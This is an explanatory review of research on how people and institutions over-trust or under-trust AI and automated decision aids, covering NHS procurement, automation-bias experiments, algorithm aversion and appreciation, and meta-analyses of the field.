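# Over-trust, under-trust and the decision to deploy AI

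## What is being decided, and what counts as too much or too little trust?

Hospitals, benefit agencies, police forces and other institutions use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them make decisions about people, such as which scan to examine first, which benefit claim to investigate and which face in a database belongs to a suspect. Someone first has to decide whether the institution should use the system at all. Both the people who make that decision and those who later work with the system can trust it more or less than its results justify. People who trust it too much accept its mistakes, while people who trust it too little make mistakes that it would have helped them avoid. Researchers studied both errors in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before the current generation of AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

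### Choosing a tool and following its advice

In July 2023 NHS England, the body that leads England's public health service, launched a £21 million fund for AI tools to diagnose chest conditions, including lung cancer. The programme covered 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital organisations (known as NHS trusts), which bought their tools through 12 regional networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the purchases in ten of the networks. Each network convened a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others to score between four and nine bids. Several panel members said the paperwork was too bulky or too technical to support an informed choice, and some doubted that they could tell the bids apart. Every hospital organisation in the network had to use whatever the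 panel chose. By June 2025 the tools were running in 43 of the 66 organisations.

A deployment decision is an institution's choice to use, refuse, continue or withdraw an AI system for a stated purpose. A reliance decision is one person's choice to follow or reject one output of a system already in use. When a network's panel decides whether to use software that reads X-rays, it makes a deployment decision. It has bids, prices and test results to go on, and its choice covers every patient the network will scan. A radiologist makes a reliance decision when the software marks a shadow on one patient's left lung and the radiologist agrees or disagrees. The radiologist has one image and years of training to go on, and can overrule the software on that image but cannot withdraw it from use. Depending on how carefully they read the images, radiologists can undermine a good choice by the panel or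 partly make up for a bad one.

The stated purpose is part of the decision to deploy AI. A hospital could use the same software to move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, or to skip the radiologist for scans the software classes as normal. It may have good grounds for the first use and none for the second.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little are misuse and disuse, which come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). In this review of research on how people work with automated equipment, Parasuraman and Riley define use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator monitors the machine badly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and they trace much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm to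 miss as little as possible without considering how rare the danger is, so most of the warnings are false and people learn to ignore them.

Abuse, by contrast, is the fault of designers or managers. It occurs when they automate a function, or install the automation, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", and leave operators with whatever duties remain. Only someone with authority over the equipment can do that, so the field had a name for one kind of bad deployment decision a quarter of a century before the NHS panels met. This 1997 definition concerns the performance of the people who work with the machine. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines abuse more widely, as automation imposed without regard to the people affected, which would also include patients and benefit claimants.

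A train crash from the year before fits it closely. In November 1995, after seeing more flat spots on train wheels, managers of the Washington Metro ended manual driving in bad weather and then all routine manual driving. On the night of 6 January 1996, a train under automatic control ran past the platform at Shady Grove station, in Maryland, on slippery rails. It hit a parked train in the yard beyond, and the moving train's operator died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* of 1996 reported no defect in the brakes. The automatic control system was safe only if trains could slow by at least 1.65 miles per hour every second, but the specification for the wheel-slide control equipment required only 0.88 on very slippery track.

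The Board put much of the blame on the transit authority's managers and directors, who had not fully understood such incompatibilities before they made automatic operation standard at all times and in all weather. Managers had also bypassed their own procedure for changing rules, and the controllers who supervised the line lacked the authority to step in. Managers had already taken the choice between manual and automatic driving away from the operator, and none of these failures depended on the operator trusting the automation too much.

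Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can also promote misuse and disuse. The Metro's ban gave operators no chance to practise driving by hand, and an operator who has lost that skill has little choice but to rely on the automation.

### Names for the errors

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they treat reliance as behaviour. The two usually occur together, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. A clinician who preferred a rival supplier's tool could easily be in this position. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review studies of the opposite case,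 in which people say they trust an AI system and then do not use it.

Over-trust means having more confidence in a system than its performance on the task warrants, and under-trust means having less. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

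Psychologists use narrower terms for how people treat automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output in place of one's own checking. A radiologist with this bias may report a tumour because the software wrongly marked one, or miss a real tumour because the software marked nothing. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs better. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm. Researchers can measure that weight by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this "weight of advice" as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's. Someone who guesses 100, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

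Algorithm aversion, unlike algorithm appreciation, is a mistake by definition, because the term covers only cases where the algorithm does better. If an algorithm forecasts better than people do, its advice deserves extra weight, so appreciation becomes over-trust only when people give the advice more weight than the algorithm's record justifies.

### Too much compared with what?

Suppose one radiologist accepts nearly everything the software marks and another ignores nearly all of it. Telling which of them is biased requires knowing how often the software is right. Over-trust and under-trust are gaps between confidence and performance, and a survey of attitudes measures only confidence. Everett and colleagues similarly distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, either of which a system can have without the other.

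The count also has to come from the task in question. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes one function of a machine from another, and the same idea applies to places and patients. A tool may read X-rays well in the hospital that supplied its training data and worse in a hospital with older scanners and sicker patients, so the same confidence can be accurate in the first hospital and over-trust in the second. If nobody has measured a system on its task, a buyer's confidence can match its performance only by luck.

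People can distrust an AI for reasons other than its performance. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust that a system works reliably (performance trust) from trust that it is ethical and sincere (moral trust). They write that autonomous weapons could turn out to be more efficient than soldiers, yet people strongly disapprove of using them in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. They add that even if a commercial AI taught and graded as well as human teachers, it would not follow that schools should replace teachers with it. Accountability is another reason to refuse an AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond AI advice* that the law can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm.

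A benefit claimant might accept that fraud-detection software is more accurate than caseworkers and still want a decision from someone who has to answer for it. Better accuracy figures would not answer this objection. The claimant has made no mistake about accuracy, so it would be wrong to call the preference algorithm aversion in the sense of a bias. Someone could still argue that a named official could answer for what the software does, or that the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of accountability, but that dispute is about rights and institutions. If the claimant also said that the software gets more cases wrong, that would be a claim about performance, which accuracy figures can refute.

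### How much a person gains from the advice

Anyone who wants to measure reliance has to look at disagreements. When doctor and software give the same answer, the doctor may have followed the software or may have reached the same view alone, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes such cases. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. A doctor who was right can hold firm or give way, and a doctor who was wrong can accept the correction or refuse it. The accuracy of a person with AI advice is then

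P(both right) + *a* × P(person wrong, AI right) + *r* × P(person right, AI wrong)

where each P is the share of cases of that kind, *a* is the rate at which the person accepts correct advice and *r* is the rate at which they reject wrong advice. Berger and colleagues use the same equation in other notation. They assume that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the cases the doctor gets wrong are no harder for the software than any others. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. Only the software is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and only the doctor is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. In the remaining 2% both are wrong, so good judgment about the software's advice doesn't help.

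Two hypothetical users of the software respond differently when it disagrees with them. A cautious user accepts 35% of its correct advice and rejects 90% of its wrong advice, for an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.35 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 85.5%. A trusting user accepts 75% and rejects only 35%, for an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.35 × 0.08 = 88.3%. If the software is right only 60% of the time, the shares of 72%, 18% and 8% become 48%, 12% and 32%, and the cautious user is more accurate.

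| | With a 90% accurate AI | With a 60% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person without advice | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Cautious user (*a* = 0.35, *r* = 0.90) | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Trusting user (*a* = 0.75, *r* = 0.35) | 88.3% | 68.2% |
| Following the AI every time | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The rates are illustrative but plausible. Berger and colleagues found that people took correct contrary advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted 77% of a model's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones.

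The trusting user behaves the same way in both columns. Compared with the doctor working alone, this behavior raises the score by 8.3 percentage points when the software is good and lowers it by 11.8 when it is poor. With these rates, trust beats caution only if the software is right more than about 85% of the time. The advice only matters when it contradicts the doctor. The poor software is right 60% of the time overall, which is better than a coin toss, but it is right in only 12 of its 44 disagreements with the doctor. The better software is right in 18 of 26.

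Even with these figures, it can be hard to tell whether someone trusts an AI too much or too little. The trusting user of the good software scores 88.3%, less than the 90% they would have scored by always following it, which suggests too little reliance. But accepting wrong advice accounts for 5.2 points of this user's avoidable errors and rejecting correct advice for 4.5, which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to the same contradiction in published experiments in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

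They propose separating two losses. The first comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, compared with a decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. The second comes from following it in the wrong cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how large the second loss can be, using an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time. The pair scores 100% if the person overrides the AI in exactly the cases where it is wrong, but only 33.3% if every override falls on a case where it was right. Persuading staff to trust the tool more or less overall would not address this second loss.

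The worked example is generous about how many mistakes the advice corrects. Cases that are hard for a doctor are often hard for software too, so the two make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the good software fails only on patients the doctor would also have got wrong, the trusting user reaches 87.5% and the cautious one 83.5%. Plain accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no hospital would. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by their payoff, so that more harmful errors can count for more.

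A hospital thinking of buying the 60% software can't decide from the accuracy figure alone, because the result also depends on how much its doctors trust the software. The hospital gains one percentage point, before counting the price, if its doctors resemble the cautious user, but loses almost twelve if they resemble the trusting user.

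## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

People who accept a machine's mistake could often have noticed it. An instrument next to the screen may contradict the advice, or their own first answer may have been right. In the 1990s, psychologists began running experiments in flight simulators to study why people follow the machine anyway, and they have studied the question since.

### Errors of omission and commission

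*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer to watch the instruments. The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button each time the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

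In an experiment reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students each faced 100 events, some students with a computer aid and others without it. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. For another six events, the aid recommended the wrong response, and students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Automation bias includes both errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice.

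The aid still improved the students' results overall. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives averages of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. Students with the aid handled about 11 more of the 88 events on which it worked properly, but about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. The total score alone doesn't show that the aid introduced mistakes the other students almost never made.

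Professional pilots also follow wrong advice from machines. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to the message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

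### Why people stop checking

The average student in the simulator followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the students did not think it was infallible. On average, they estimated that its recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Judging by these estimates, the average student under-trusted the aid.

People follow wrong advice partly because it saves effort. To check a prompt, a student had to find the right gauge, read it and compare it with the message, all while steering. Pressing the button the message recommended took no further thought. The same thing happens with newer tools. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. People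 with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes, though this is weaker evidence about causes because attitudes were not randomly assigned.

Attention matters most for errors of omission. Once a machine monitors the gauges, a person has less reason to look at them and can miss an event that the machine also misses. In the simulator, Skitka found no sign that students with the aid used their spare attention for something else, as designers hope people will. They kept the symbol on its target no better than students without the aid and rated the session as equally difficult.

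People also tend to try less hard when they share a task, and sharing it with a computer can have the same effect. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their errors in hindsight. In a second experiment, Skitka had some students fly in pairs, and the pairs made both kinds of error about as often as students flying alone.

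People also follow wrong advice because they think the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds. On most events, following it did make them more accurate. Aviation Today adds that the cause may be self-doubt. A pilot who has not been following the flight closely may assume that the computer has detected something they missed.

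These explanations leave open whether people dismiss the contrary evidence or never look at it. To find out, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The students read how reliable each source was, from 50% to 90%, and chose which engine to shut down. With both pieces of evidence side by side, they mostly went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than judging them less believable. However, the students who read the scenario were under no time pressure, and real instruments do not display a reliability percentage.

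Another scenario showed that some of the effect may have little to do with computers. Students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when only one of two sources recommended it. They tended to follow whichever source recommended the shutdown, especially when a mistake could endanger people nearby. Automated warnings usually tell people to do something, so some people who obey a false one may simply be choosing the action that seems safer.

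Time pressure makes it harder to check a machine's answer. A person with seven seconds may have time to form a first impression and read the machine's answer, but not to compare the two. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment on identifying aircraft, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits, but their pictures also hid part of the aircraft, which is a good reason to take advice, so the size of the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate.

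### The trouble with a good record

Each of these pressures grows when the machine is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who checked every recommendation of the aid in the simulator would have found a mistake about once in 17 checks. With a system that is right 99.9% of the time, they would find one about once in a thousand checks, so each check would take the same effort but be much less likely to reveal a mistake.

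A more accurate machine can lead to worse results if its users check it less. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, which leaves uncaught mistakes in 1% of cases. If the maker then cuts the error rate to 2% and the users, reassured, stop checking, uncaught mistakes rise to 2% of cases. In this invented example, checking has to fall a long way to cancel out such a large improvement, but it would not have to fall as far with a smaller one.

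Checking a machine's advice less is sometimes reasonable, for instance when mistakes do little harm and checks are slow. But people can carry the habit into conditions where the machine's past record no longer applies, and without checks they can't find out. They may also become worse at checking. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

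Alberdi (2009) objects to calling all such errors "over-reliance" because their causes differ. The term implies that the person trusts the machine too much, which can lead the organisation to respond with training or new procedures. An operator who doubts the machine but has no time to look at a second screen needs a different remedy.

### How a citation can help and mislead

If people follow wrong advice because checking it is laborious, showing them the evidence should help. Some medical language models now search a library of documents and cite the passages they base an answer on. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how doctors use these citations. The system studied, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook to answer multiple-choice questions. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries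 each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians who were wrong accepted CORA's correction far more often if they thought at least one citation supported it. That belief also made physicians far more likely to give up a right answer when CORA was wrong.

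| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was sensible for the physicians to treat supporting citations as a sign that CORA was right. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found one that supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a physician who is unsure of the answer can see only whether the sources seem to support the advice, and can't directly see whether it is correct. Apparent support makes both right and wrong answers more convincing, so a physician who gives it weight will accept more good advice and more bad advice. Apparent support could help without doing harm only if it were always absent when CORA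 was wrong, and it was present in 23 of the 48 cases in the bottom row. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

The evidence that citations cause this behaviour is weaker than the size of the differences suggests. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its sources more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, and no group was given only a second chance to think, which might have raised accuracy by itself. The two figures for wrong advice are based on 23 and 25 decisions. The paper gives a range of 17% to 53% for the lower figure and 79% to 100% for the higher, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

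By the same counts, these physicians missed more correct answers by rejecting CORA's advice than by following it. They rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. CORA was right in most of the disagreements, so this balance would shift with a less accurate system. It would also shift if the 17 errors did more harm than the 61, which multiple-choice questions can't measure.

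### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers who use AI to identify targets may have seconds to decide whether to believe it. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had also attended university. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then saw a suggested answer from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their own. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

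Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the analysed trials and members of the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These percentages are shares of all analysed trials, so the first two understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Kahn and colleagues estimated that rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, using a statistical model that covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

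Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot establish that. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The statistical model adjusts for skill, but only with the score from five practice rounds, which is a rough measure.

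Another result fits better with the idea that the cadets used advice more carefully. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers, human and AI, as extensively tested and others as still in training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a tested adviser and 4.6% with one in training. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often with both, in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds.

The high figures for rejecting correct advice should be interpreted more cautiously. Kahn and colleagues call these rejections algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that people may just have been confident in their first answer. The term also usually means rejecting an algorithm that is better than one's own judgment, and people here were not doing that, because the AI was wrong as often as it was right.

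The number of trials raises a further doubt. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, and they count 1,592 of these for the public. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce only about 1,560 trials with AI advice, and advice that is randomly right or wrong would contradict only about half of the first answers. So many of the "rejections" were probably cases in which someone had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. This problem affects the finding on wrong advice less. Cadets were right more often to begin with, so wrong advice should have contradicted them more often, and they still followed it less.

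### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from the larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz and questions about what the person had heard of AI and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. According to their model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

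Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, people with no background are wary of AI, beginners have learned what it can do, and experts have also learned where it fails. If that is right, giving an agency's staff a brief introduction to AI could make them more willing to follow it than giving them no training at all.

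The figures only partly support that conclusion. They include every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so they show whom the AI influenced but not who made more mistakes because of it. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so there is little data on the high end of the scale. People also weren't assigned to learn more or less about AI, so those who had learned a lot may have differed in other ways.

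### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official who makes decisions about people may follow a machine's advice for some of them and overrule it for others, rather than being more or less willing to follow it in general, as the experiments so far assume. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested both possibilities in the Netherlands. They asked participants to act as members of a school board and choose which of three new teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide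 which to believe.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following a score more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from consultants, and they did not find it in any of their three studies. In the first, with 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when an algorithm had produced it and 11.9% when consultants had. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference well within chance. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, fewer followed the algorithm (4.8%) than the consultants (8.6%).

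This test is narrower than the one in the flight simulator because it measures only whether the word "algorithm" adds authority to a score, not whether people skip their own checks. The participants had nothing to look up, because the written evaluation was in the same table as the score. Skitka's students also showed no preference for the computer when they could see both sources together. The result may not apply to a caseworker who has to open another file to find the contrary evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc offer another explanation, which is that their participants had little experience of algorithms that work well, whereas pilots use reliable automation every day. They expect deference to grow if officials gain that experience.

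To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. In the second study, participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. It was no larger when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants, so the algorithm did not appear to worsen the prejudice, but it did not remove the prejudice either.

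The effect did not replicate in the third study, where the civil servants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often, at 5.0% compared with 8.3%. Selective adherence is still a plausible description of how some officials behave, although these experiments don't settle the question. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research by Stevenson on courts in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one.

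The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those of foreign descent. The participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it more likely that the scandal had made them alert to discrimination and suspicious of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

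## Why do people and institutions reject AI that would help?

The Dutch civil servants had good reason to be wary of algorithms, because they had just seen one help to ruin many families. People also reject algorithms over much smaller failures, including forecast errors smaller than their own would have been. Psychologists have disagreed since 2015 about how common this is, because experiments with a slightly different design find that people tend to favour algorithms.

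### Forecasters who dropped the better model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers at a business school. Each person read the test scores, interview ratings and work experience in real former applicants' files, then guessed how well each applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

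The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each close forecast. The model's forecasts were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, compared with 0.16 for people's. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were much less likely to choose it than those who had not.

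The largest of the five studies had 1,036 participants and used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about four places on average, and people were off by about eight. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of this study's data, gives the number of people in each group who bet on the model.

| What people had seen | Chose the model |
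|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's errors made people less willing to use it, even though seeing their own larger errors did not make them less willing to rely on their own judgment. On average, their own forecasts earned 30 cents out of a possible dollar, while the model's would have earned 49. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

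Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A more charitable reading is that people started with expectations that were far too high and then lowered them. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only about six. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15 or 16, still too high but closer.

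Other answers from the same study count against this reading. People who had seen both sets of forecasts put the model's average miss at 6.5 places, when it was 4.4. People who had seen neither guessed 5.1, so on this measure experience made beliefs less accurate. The group that saw both also put their own average miss at 8.3 places, which was almost exactly right. So on average they thought the model was better than they were, but 58% of them still bet on themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters also chose the human, so lower confidence in the model can't be the whole explanation.

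When people reject AI after a mistake, the kind of mistake may matter more than the fact that a machine made it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even a novice can confidently recognise. These errors put people off an algorithm more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, one of which used a large language model, people avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the machine. If that holds generally, people have less of a double standard than Dietvorst and colleagues suppose. This reaction could still affect AI more, because software that outperforms radiologists overall may occasionally make an error that no radiologist would.

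People may also get over a bad experience with an algorithm. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* found no aversion immediately after an otherwise good algorithm gave bad advice, and its estimates suggest that people gave the algorithm's advice more weight as the task went on. This 2023 experiment had only 87 participants, too few to overturn the earlier result, but its repeated forecasts resemble a radiologist's daily use of a tool more than a single bet does.

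### Guessers who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and could revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% of the way when it was attributed to other people.

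The result was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mainly from the mailing list of a society that studies decision making, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

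The two sets of results are compatible, because nobody in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and gave no information about past performance, 66% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. In the 2015 study, the group without experience of the model also leaned towards it, by 54% to 46%. That study found that people dislike algorithms after watching them err, though many later writers cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

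Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the reused airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, compared with the 66% who chose it over their own. People discount advice from almost anyone, typically moving only 30% to 35% of the way towards it. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment, which may also explain why the West Point cadets so often stuck to their first answer.

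People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still under-trust the algorithm. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. They gave the single person's advice about a quarter of the weight and the algorithm's about a third. According to Logg and colleagues, they would have been most accurate giving the person's advice half the weight and the algorithm's all of it, so they underweighted the algorithm by more.

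Forecasting experience did not make people more willing to take advice. Seventy US national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government, gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary internet users who had received the same advice from an algorithm. The comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy experts lose by discounting advice, though better evidence that they discount it.

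### What hundreds of comparisons show

Researchers have run several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to determine when people prefer AI. The broadest, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), covers 163 studies and 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they think that AI is more capable at the task and that the task does not call for attention to someone's individual circumstances. Where both conditions held, the average effect was *d* = 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise it was *d* = −0.50, in favour of humans.

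Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If people rate human advisers at 5.0 on average and AI advisers at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is −0.50. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person who rated the human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A *d* of 0.27 corresponds to about 58%. These tendencies are real, but the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal.

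MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, attributes the resistance to people's wish to be seen as unique. The fraud example should worry a benefits agency, because someone who thinks of fraud detection as sorting data may forget that each flagged family has its own circumstances.

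Single studies differ widely from these averages. In an analysis that leaves out eight outliers, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that four out of five new studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67 in the condition most favourable to AI, so some would find a preference for humans. An agency therefore can't use the framework to predict how its own staff will react to a particular tool.

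The effects also measure preference, whether or not it is mistaken. A patient who prefers a doctor to a less accurate program is counted as averse to AI, even though the choice is sound. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 comparisons with 76,142 consumers, also measures preference in this way. It finds a smaller average resistance (*d* = −0.21) and argues that the resistance changes rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

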